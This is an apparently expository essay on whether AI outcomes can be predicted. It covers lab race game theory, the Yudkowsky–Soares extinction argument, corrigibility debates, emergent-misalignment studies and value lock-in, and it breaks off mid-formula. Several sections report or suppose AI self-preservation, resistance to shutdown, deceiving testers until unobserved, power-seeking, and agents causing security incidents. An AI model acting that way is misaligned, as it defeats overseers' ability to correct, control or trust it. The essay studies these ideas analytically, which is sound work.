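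The other conditions are also open to doubt. A few companies train the most capable models, and a million copies of one model may differ very little. Companies can also choose which traits to carry over to the next model, much as breeders made dogs tamer than wolves. This comparison fails if an AI can hide its behavior, because a company that removes only the AIs it catches deceiving people may be left with the ones that deceive better.

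### Two places to settle

Even if the rules stay the same, delegation to AI may have more than one stable end state. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates some tasks to an AI and whose skill grows with practice and decays without it. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at a single level. But if the person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, they can end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything, and both states are stable.

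With the model's standard settings, a person whose skill equals the AI's, at 0.5, has a threshold at a delegation rate of one third. If they start by delegating 32% of tasks, they end up independent, but if they start at 34%, they end up completely dependent. A better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to dependence. It can also improve the person's results for a while before they become worse than they would have been without AI, so the person may not notice the danger.

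Real people won't reach such extremes, and the model covers one learner, not a society. But an organization could get caught in the same loop. A tax office that lets AI decide more cases will train fewer inspectors, and the AI will then look better by comparison. Hila argues that individually sensible choices like this can add up to a prisoner's dilemma in which shared standards of knowledge decline, and that professional norms can prevent this. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, add that the timing and scale of an AI's release, or even its interface design, may determine which equilibrium a society reaches. If they are right, competition can be strong without determining the outcome.

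### The race in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-developer game predicts this choice for a company that expects its rivals to race.

The training pauses later that year fit a prisoner's dilemma less well, because in that game nobody holds back alone. After security incidents involving their own AI agents, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in August that they had paused some training, and OpenAI announced another pause in September. The August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, and an AI that attacks other people's computers is a legal and commercial problem for the company that made it. The pauses therefore fit the version of the game in which racing alone hurts the company that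 does it. They are not evidence that either company would give up a lead to prevent a disaster that hadn't yet harmed it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of rival companies Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. These statements fit either version of the game, since developers trapped in a prisoner's dilemma would also want a rule that bound everyone. Critics suspect another motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

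On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It is consistent with the race prediction, because no company has to give up a lead to comply.

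Gan estimates how much a limit on speed would matter, using a model of three companies close to building AI that surpasses human scientists. If they race, they build it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they use to make AI more capable would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. If every company instead raised the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, without such a limit, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

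The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the model starts from 25% instead, the common rule cuts the risk to about 4%. Gan also set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. The model therefore assumes a race and cannot be evidence that one will happen.

It can still be used to check the common argument that a company achieves nothing by slowing down alone. When one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take advantage. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

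## Check whether a system's goal would fix the outcome

The models of racing take the danger of the finished AI as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction is about that danger. Their comparison with the chess program Stockfish supports only one part of the argument, that a superintelligence would achieve its goals.

A club player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. The player can still predict the winner. In a footnote on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this seems odd, since the moves entirely determine the result. If the player imagined the whole game, choosing the best move they could find for each side, the imagined game would be roughly even. They expect Stockfish to win because they have seen its past results.

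Chess players summarize results in Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game (1 for a win, half for a draw) is:

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800, 10^(−*D*/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and Stockfish is rated around 3600 on computer rating lists. The two scales don't match exactly, because the programs on those lists play each other, not people.

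We can trust the 0.99 because ratings come from many games, all played from the same starting position under the same rules. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligences against humanity. The starting position also matters, since a grandmaster would almost certainly beat Stockfish if the engine had to start without its queen. And some games leave no room for greater skill, such as tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can draw with any computer.

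Someone who uses the chess example therefore has to show that the real world rewards intelligence as much as chess does, and enough to overcome humans' initial control of all the power stations, chip factories and armies. Soares offers the history of our species as evidence in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Humans fly faster, higher and with heavier cargo than other animals, and they reached the moon although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering. This shows that intelligence can be very valuable, but humans took a very long time to build their advantage, and the other animals weren't watching for it.

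### A goal can act as an attractor

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, connects goals with the bowls and valleys of equilibrium reasoning. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends at 1.41421. Another example is a team of builders, who replace a wall in the morning if someone removes it at night.

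A ball in a valley also fits the definition, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The robot's moves depend on what is in its way, but the result stays the same, so the result is easier to predict than the moves.

But a small change to the robot's memory would make it carry the ball somewhere else, while no small change to a ball would make it roll somewhere else. Flint calls this property of the robot *retargetability*. Stockfish has it too, since a programmer could make it try to lose by reversing the sign of the number it uses to judge positions. We can see where a ball will roll by looking at the valley, but we can't tell where a robot will take the ball just by knowing that the robot is good at moving balls.

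Flint also notes that every basin has limits, and some disturbances can push a system outside them. A robot that copes easily with obstacles may fail if someone damages a few of its circuits. So even a very capable AI might not reach its goal if people could still switch it off.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect greater intelligence to bring better goals. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to whatever happened, it gets 0.8 on average by claiming certainty and only 0.68 by honestly answering 80%. (The website gives 0.64, which leaves out the days when the sky isn't blue.) If they use the logarithm of that probability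 instead, the honest answer scores best, with an average of −0.50, compared with −0.93 for answering 99% and −0.69 for 50%.

Good predictors with the same information end up making similar predictions, but equally skilled agents can steer toward different goals, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides. "Accuracy converges; steering does not," Yudkowsky and Soares write. This is a good argument against assuming that a smart enough AI will be kind, but it doesn't show that people can't choose an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could in principle, but think it is hard in practice, partly because nobody has a simple score for good goals that an AI couldn't game.

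### What most goals have in common

To predict what an AI will do without knowing its goal, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on *instrumental convergence*, the argument that very different goals call for the same means. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, lists five such means: preserving oneself, protecting one's current goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paper clips would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off.

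Counting possible goals gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it reach any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will prefer to keep running in 90% of cases. With 99 other outcomes, it will do so in 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021 for AIs that always make the best possible choice.

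Trainers don't pick goals at random, which weakens this argument. If they reward an AI for shutting down when asked, the share of all possible goals that favor shutting down is little evidence about the goal this AI will have. Some goals also need few resources. Stockfish captures pieces and protects its king, which is instrumental convergence within chess, but it doesn't try to acquire more computers because it searches only over chess moves. The argument applies to an AI that plans in the real world and can always achieve its goal slightly better with more resources.

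Some evidence suggests that current AI systems behave this way. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that AI agents protected themselves in experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, in situations set up to test for this. *Institutional AI* cites an earlier review that found no clear case of an AI fully and intentionally seeking power. The review's explanation was that AI systems were probably not sophisticated enough yet. That may be right, but the absence of such cases was still slight evidence against the theory. The incidents that led companies to pause some training in 2026 make the review look dated, but an agent that breaks rules to finish a task isn't necessarily seeking lasting power.

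### From training to extinction

The argument for extinction has three steps:

1. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose.
2. Almost all such goals leave no room for humans, because the AI has other uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and because people might get in its way.
3. A superintelligence achieves its goals.

In a book passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict" and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These claims are compatible, just as someone who can't predict the winning numbers in a lottery can still predict that a particular ticket will lose.

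We can be sure of that because we know how the machine draws the balls. If someone had weighted them, a particular ticket might win often. Training is like a lottery with weighted balls, since it starts from human writing and then rewards behavior that humans like. So the two statements are compatible, but only for someone who knows roughly how training distributes goals, because without that knowledge they couldn't call any result vanishingly unlikely.

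It also matters how many of an AI's possible goals would let people survive. People could survive even if an AI didn't share all their values. The Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system and cared even slightly about human survival could leave us our share and give up very little. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could easily care about something close to human welfare but not close enough. They write that most goals related to friendly role-playing "don't produce good (or even survivable) results" when an AI pursues them as hard as it can. For example, an AI that valued cheerful conversations might replace us with simulated people who are easier to cheer up.

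The book's title implies that each of the three steps is almost certain. If each were 90% likely, given the ones before it, extinction would be 73% likely. If each were 60% likely, extinction would be 22% likely. For extinction to be 95% likely, each step would have to be more than 98% likely. Even a 22% chance of extinction would be a very good reason not to build a superintelligence, but someone who believes that estimate can't say the outcome is settled.

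### Who is playing, and for what?

When a commenter brought up the chess engine Stockfish in the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, Barnett called the comparison "dramatically underspecified". Chess has exactly two players, each of whom wins only if the other loses, and its rules define winning. He asked why any of this should be true of humans and AGI.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires humans and an AI to conflict over the things people need to live, but the whole relationship doesn't have to be zero-sum. People who want different things usually trade, and both sides gain. But trade protects the weaker side only while it can offer something that the stronger side can't get another way using fewer resources. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after engines had taken over their work. Unlike horses, though, humans start out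 owning land and writing laws.

Barnett also asked why all the humans should be on one side and all the AIs on the other. AIs with different goals might hold each other back, and some might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to young dragons with different owners. Once grown, the dragons "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave. A better reason to expect AIs to combine against us would be that they could check each other's promises by inspecting each other's code, which they couldn't do with a human. The argument still depends on every powerful AI lacking concern for people, which is more likely if all companies use similar training methods and make the same mistakes.

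He also asked whether the AI would want to win at all, since it might not pursue goals in the way the example assumes. The book's defenders answer that companies will train AI to be persistent, because customers pay for systems that finish difficult jobs. A persistent system that keeps getting smarter will eventually find that getting around a safeguard is useful. This is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to build a power-hungry AI on purpose.

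Finally, Barnett asked what it would mean for an AI to win. It could end up with more resources than humanity, or it could kill everyone. A person who loses at chess can go home unharmed. The chess analogy supports the prediction that a much more capable AI would get its way where its goals conflict with ours, but how bad that would be for us depends entirely on its goals.

### Evolution and gradient descent

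Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main analogy for how an AI could end up with goals nobody chose. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex, and who invented ice cream and condoms, rather than people who care about leaving as many descendants as possible.

Barnett and colleagues reply that AI companies have much finer control than evolution did. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. *Gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks, directly adjusts all the connections, a little at a time, to bring the network's output closer to what the trainers want. Barnett and colleagues think this is more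 like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

This is a good reason to expect AIs to match their training more closely than humans match what natural selection favored. But gradient descent can correct only the errors that appear during training. Two AIs could give the same answers to every training question even if one aims to help people and the other aims for their approval. Neither makes an error, so gradient descent would not correct either one. They would behave differently only when people would approve of something that harms them. The comparison with upbringing has a similar weakness, because children also learn which rules they can break when nobody is looking.

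Engineers found such differences in cars and planes by testing one version after another. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their ideas on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but that the ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two kinds of AI. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody found a complete solution.

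Yudkowsky has answered that even slow progress leaves a gap between AIs that can't defeat us and AIs that can. If two dozen things change across that gap, researchers might see early signs of half of them and foresee half of the rest, but he expects at least some of the remaining six to surprise them. A critic replied that something always changes, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that testing will fail, one has to explain why a particular difference matters. The best candidate is that an AI with bad goals might understand that people are testing it and behave well until it no longer needs to, in which case more time for testing helps only if people can detect the deception.

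### Two attractors with opposite outcomes

Soares argues that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its *alignment*, meaning how well its goals fit what people want. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because logic and the facts are the same everywhere. He therefore describes capability as "something like an attractor well". But this attractor doesn't determine what the AI is trying to achieve, and he sees no similar force pulling its goals towards what people want. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes very good at things far outside its training and the methods that had kept it obedient stop working.

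The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an attractor with the opposite outcome in 2017. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people to correct it and keeps them in control. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) quotes his argument that a corrigible AI "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's preferences", even if its own preferences differ slightly from the overseer's. Each generation of AI would then help people make the next one more corrigible. If he is right, developers don't have to get an AI's goals exactly right, only close enough for this process to work.

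The disagreement is about whether a small error in an AI's goals shrinks or grows as AI improves. If each generation keeps 80% of the previous generation's error, about 11% is left after ten generations. If each generation makes the error 20% larger, it grows about sixfold over the same span. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect the error to shrink, and Soares's gives a reason to expect it to grow once the AI can see that correction would interfere with its goals. Both could be right about AIs at different levels of capability.

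*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that repeated testing and repair will make AIs better at first, but argues that this will stop working too early. Its main example is a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks, but not what salt and large waves do to the hull. Suppose a design has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and each round of repairs fixes half of the visible ones that remain. The total falls from 100 to 60, 40, 30 and 25, but never below the 20 faults that tests cannot reveal.

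Shipbuilders can avoid this problem because they can calculate the stress from waves. The essay argues that nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's goals will change as it learns and reflects, and concludes that this way of building AGI is "near guaranteed to fail". The author reached this conclusion by imagining faults that would pass every test, and admits that looking hard for such faults could make them seem more likely than they are. The essay therefore gives a good reason to doubt the basin, but its near certainty is based on judgment rather than measurement.

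*AI Corrigibility Debate* records a discussion between Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, and Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher there. Both consider superintelligent AI an imminent extinction threat, but they disagree about the corrigibility basin. Harms thinks the most plausible way to survive building such an AI is to make corrigibility its only goal, while Gillen doubts that this would lead to better behavior early enough. Even Harms has warned that a large redesign could push an AI out of the basin.

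Other researchers are trying to build in corrigibility without relying on a natural attractor. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts correction, without making the AI worse at its task. So far, the evidence that AIs can learn such goals comes from two experiments in simple grid worlds, with AIs far less capable than a superintelligence.

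*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, traces it partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will work on their own and how much people will supervise them. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motive to obey can apply that motive in a wide range of new situations. Pessimists ask how anyone would distinguish that motive from one that has only looked like obedience so far. The reviewer ends up mostly pessimistic.

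### What training does outside its own subject

Researchers can't test how a superintelligence's goals would generalize, but they can train today's models on a narrow task and see what else changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. They hadn't trained it to do that, so the result supports the claim that training can have unintended effects.

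*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve openly available models, and examined more than a million answers. GPT-4o behaved badly again, but only two of the other twelve did so consistently. The bad behavior usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so trainers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. When models were trained on medical questions, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. But larger models were more susceptible, and in the medical experiments the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90. This makes it less likely that the problem will disappear as AI improves.

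The spread isn't random either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about subjects such as cooking and cybersecurity. They converted each rate of unsafe answers into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, *z*, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The results then lay close to a straight line:

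> *z* outside the training subject = α + β × *z* inside it

The slope β measures how strongly the behavior spreads. In one experiment, researchers trained models on medical questions and then asked them about do-it-yourself repairs. Changing only the first three layers of each model's network gave a slope of 0.63, and changing only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose the rate of unsafe medical answers rises from 50% to 84%, and the rate for repairs starts at 16%. The repair rate would then rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. So trainers can limit how far a behavior spreads as well as predict it.

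When the researchers fitted all five models together, the lines explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the main comparisons between subjects. When they left out one model and predicted its rates of unsafe answers from the others, the typical figure fell to 67%. These rates are far from "practically impossible to predict", but they measure answers to single questions, not goals that an AI pursued for months.

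*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) adds that bad training had less effect on questions that the original model represented as less similar to the training examples. This is reassuring about bad training, but it is worrying if good training also has less effect on less similar questions, because a superintelligence would face situations very unlike anything in its training.

Prediction was harder in the broadest test so far. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. In 240 runs on three models, they strengthened one trait at a time, using instructions, examples in the prompt and two kinds of training, and measured how the others changed. In successful runs, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target trait.

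Some of the changes were unwelcome. Training for cooperation made models more willing to carry out harmful requests and more inclined to punish people, and models that learned to claim to be sentient often became more power-seeking. A company could choose a harmless-sounding goal and get unwanted behavior along with it, which is similar to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear on a far larger scale.

The researchers then compared ways to predict the side effects of training on example answers. They scored each method by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 a useless one. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model, scored about 0.35. The best method, which scored 0.71, was to train other models the same way and observe the effects. It worked across models with 9 billion and 120 billion parameters (adjustable connections), so experiments on weaker AIs may give some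 warning about stronger ones. Nobody knows whether it would still work for an AI that could recognize the experiment and had a reason to hide the result.

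## Check whether the outcome would last

A predicted outcome can come about and then disappear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who stopped the worship of all Egyptian gods but one. He gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after his death the old religion gradually came back and people demolished many of the monuments. Anyone who claims to know where AI development ends therefore has to show that the final state would last. Showing this isn't enough, because a world can be certain to settle into some permanent state without anyone knowing which one.

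### A world with two ways to settle

Suppose that the long-run future of a world is still open. Each decade, the world has a 10% chance of settling permanently into state A and a 5% chance of settling permanently into state B. Otherwise it stays open. (The numbers are invented.)

| Years from now | Still open | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| 100 | 20% | 54% | 27% |
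| 300 | 1% | 66% | 33% |

The chance that the world is still open after ten decades is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. It will almost certainly settle into A or B eventually, and either state would last forever, but A is only twice as likely as B. As with the bismuth atom, waiting doesn't improve the forecast until the world settles, because the odds stay at two to one while it is open.

If people in this world halve both chances, they gain time, but A is still twice as likely in the end. If they halve only the chance of A, the two states become equally likely.

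Small differences in how long the states last can matter even more. Suppose a world in A has a 1% chance each decade of becoming open again, while B is still permanent. A remains the more likely state for about nine centuries, but after ten thousand years about 97% of such worlds would be in B, because they can leave A but not B.

Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to our world. If it has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. But the chance might not stay fixed. If the 15% chance of settling halved every decade, the world would have a 73% chance of never settling. They reply that if stable states have become permanently unlikely, something has already stabilized the world to some extent.

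Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, gives a reason to expect that permanent arrangements will remain possible. A society that opposes them will have repeated chances to change its mind, and if it does, it may need only a few years to make its arrangements permanent.

### Storing a goal for a billion years

*Lock-in* usually means the point after which an outcome is impossible or very difficult to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead define it as a drop in uncertainty about the long run, after which far fewer outcomes are realistic possibilities. Their definition covers cases such as a ruler who could change the law at any time but never will.

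Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to keep many features of society stable for millions or even trillions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. People could stabilize society in many different forms, so the result would depend on what happens early on. They contrast their view with four others. Three imply that the future is basically determined already, because humanity will die out, evolution will favor whatever reproduces best, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. The fourth is that the future will never be predictable.

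To last, an institution would first have to preserve its goal. A future institution could store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail and ask it about new situations, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology.

It would also have to prevent copying errors. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimates how many copies this would take. He starts from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged.

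Suppose instead that the institution keeps three copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day. An error becomes permanent only if two copies fail on the same day, but a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would still accumulate more than a million errors. With five copies, three would have to fail on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Finnveden would keep five such sets in different places, 25 copies in all, in case of earthquakes and careless engineers.

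The calculation assumes that copies fail independently and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. It also covers only stored data. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals even if the computer makes no errors.

To limit this drift, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for every important decision. It could brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions. It could also reset working AIs often and have less exposed copies supervise them.

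All this requires AIs that share the institution's goal to begin with, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build them. They think a dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies do, because human-level AI would be enough and, without competitors, the institution could use slow and expensive methods.

The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. Its AI soldiers and officials would not refuse orders, and in the extreme case it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell sixfold per decade, at the slow end of the historical range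 they cite, the yearly cost per person would be about $2,400 after twenty years.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or causing a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, the average wait for such a disaster would be a million years. An institution run by AIs could last longer, since it wouldn't need crops, which could fail if dust blocked the sun.

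They are more confident about preserving information and preventing disruption than about keeping an AI's goals from drifting. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Over billions of years it might meet aliens, and eventually it would run out of usable energy.

### MacAskill's estimate

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that something of this kind is fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes. One mechanism is a constitution enforced by AGI, which he compares to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers could also gain more control over the future by living forever, designing successors who share their values, or altering their own minds so that they never change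 their views.

Other developments would remove things that have disrupted rulers' plans. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had invented everything important. A single world power would have no rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

These mechanisms may not work equally well on their own. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Immortality would extend a dictator's rule much more if he also had an army that could not rebel.

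MacAskill thinks a government could last forever without having the means to do so at the start. It might secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". To last forever, it must also reduce its risk of losing power quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

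MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the "expected variance" in how valuable the future turns out to be by about a third. *Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we score possible futures from 0 to 100 and the variance is now 900, which makes the standard deviation (its square root) 30 points. Cutting the variance by a third, to 600, would lower the standard deviation to about 24, so the typical error of a forecast would shrink by only about a fifth.

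"Expected" means that this figure is an average over the ways the century could go. There might be a one in three chance that everything is settled this century and a two in three chance that nothing is. Or part of the question might be settled however the century goes. Both cases would give the same figure, and we couldn't tell from either whether the future will be good.

In the world with states A and B, the expected variance falls by 15% per decade, because that is the chance of settling. MacAskill's estimate works out to a fall of about 5% per decade between now and 2100. This is his own judgment, and he writes that he is not confident the events behind it will occur. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) starts within ten years at more than one in three in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in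 stone*, a summary of the essay. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely should expect a smaller fall in variance.

He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or AI taking control. One reason may be that he thinks extinction would determine less about the long-term future than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

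### What could still change a settled world

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects to an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values still change. Software doesn't die either, but he says it "consistently rots".

Resetting an AI answers only part of this objection, because the world around the AI can still change. A perfect copy of a program from 1990 may be useless on a modern computer because the hardware and software around it have changed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious institution could also halt technological and social change, but only if it had enough power over everyone else.

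Wei Dai, who commented on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*, describes an error that copying would not catch. In the example, a civilization has committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much, but the argument exploits a flaw in how the AIs reason. A majority vote among copies won't help if they all share the flaw.

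Finnveden replies that the civilization could avoid giving its AIs any task that resembles ethics or philosophy, though he adds that this "seems like a bad idea". Dai doubts that the civilization could separate philosophy from technology, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. He also thinks that how much a society must give up for lock-in matters more than whether lock-in is possible. If the only way to make a society permanent destroys 99% of what its founders value, few of them would choose it.

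Rivals may be the most serious obstacle to a lasting outcome. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove aging, natural disasters and most internal disorder as causes of change, but could not so easily remove the threat of attack by other societies. Another commenter, Trammell, asks whether a civilization that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would lose to less careful competitors. Finnveden answers that it would need that much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. Competitors would also have reason to prevent random errors, which might split a careless civilization into factions.

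MacAskill responds to the threat of attack by suggesting that defense may become permanently easier than attack. He concedes that such an advantage has never lasted, since attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches. He expects space to be different because the stars are so far apart, but nobody has tested this.

Competition itself could lead to a predictable outcome. Hanson notes that, in a stable universe, rivalry might make the "fittest" values the most common without anyone imposing them. Karnofsky similarly describes a future in which the most ambitious and hardest-working digital beings fill most of the galaxy. Kulveit and colleagues' claim about losing control also depends on competition to keep the outcome stable, because in their account no ruler has to enforce it. The outcome would last only if the competitive pressure continued or people had lost the means to reverse it.

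Another objection is that history has always been in flux. MacAskill replies with the example of a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. This is a good answer to the claim that past change rules out future stability. But even if we knew that history would settle, we couldn't predict from that alone which outcome it would settle into.

### When the far future becomes predictable

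MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may later set or shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review, says his claim that societies start out plastic and later become rigid is contentious. If he is right, people living after society has become rigid could predict the far future much better than we can. If AGI reliably enforced a constitution, for example, a citizen could learn a lot about life a million years later by reading it. We can't, because nobody has written that constitution and we don't know who would.

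*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) examines the objection that the effects of our actions on the very distant future may be nearly impossible to predict. Lock-in would weaken that objection for people who live after it, but it would do so for people who live before it only if they can tell which actions make one final state more likely than another.

Of the outcomes in the four test claims, human extinction depends least on other conditions to last. Full automation would be easier to undo if people kept political control, because they could later reserve some work for humans. Barnett and colleagues' claim would require competition, or a power that wanted automation to continue, to prevent that.

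## Extend a trend and give it an error range

The fourth test claim, that AI systems will reach a given level of capability by a given date, relies on extending a series of measurements. Economists and engineers have made forecasts this way for decades, so we can check how wrong they usually are and use the typical error to give a range instead of a single curve.

### Six steps, with solar panels

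Suppose it is 2013 and we want to predict the price of solar panels in 2030.

1. Choose a series. We use the price per watt of capacity, adjusted for inflation, from 1980 to 2013, when it was $0.82.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each price. A price that falls by the same percentage every year then falls by the same amount every year, so the curve becomes a straight line.
3. Average the yearly steps. For solar panels the average is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year.
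4. Measure how much the steps scatter around that average. Their standard deviation, σ (sigma), is 0.15, so a single year can easily hide the trend.
5. Project the average step forward. After 17 years, the price is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.
6. Attach an error range that widens with every year.

The average in the third step depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out when we add up the yearly changes. A forecaster who starts the series in an unusually expensive year will therefore get a steeper trend.

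For the last step, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of the price as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by the average step plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever it ended up. A forecast made *h* years ahead from *m* past steps then has an average squared error of about:

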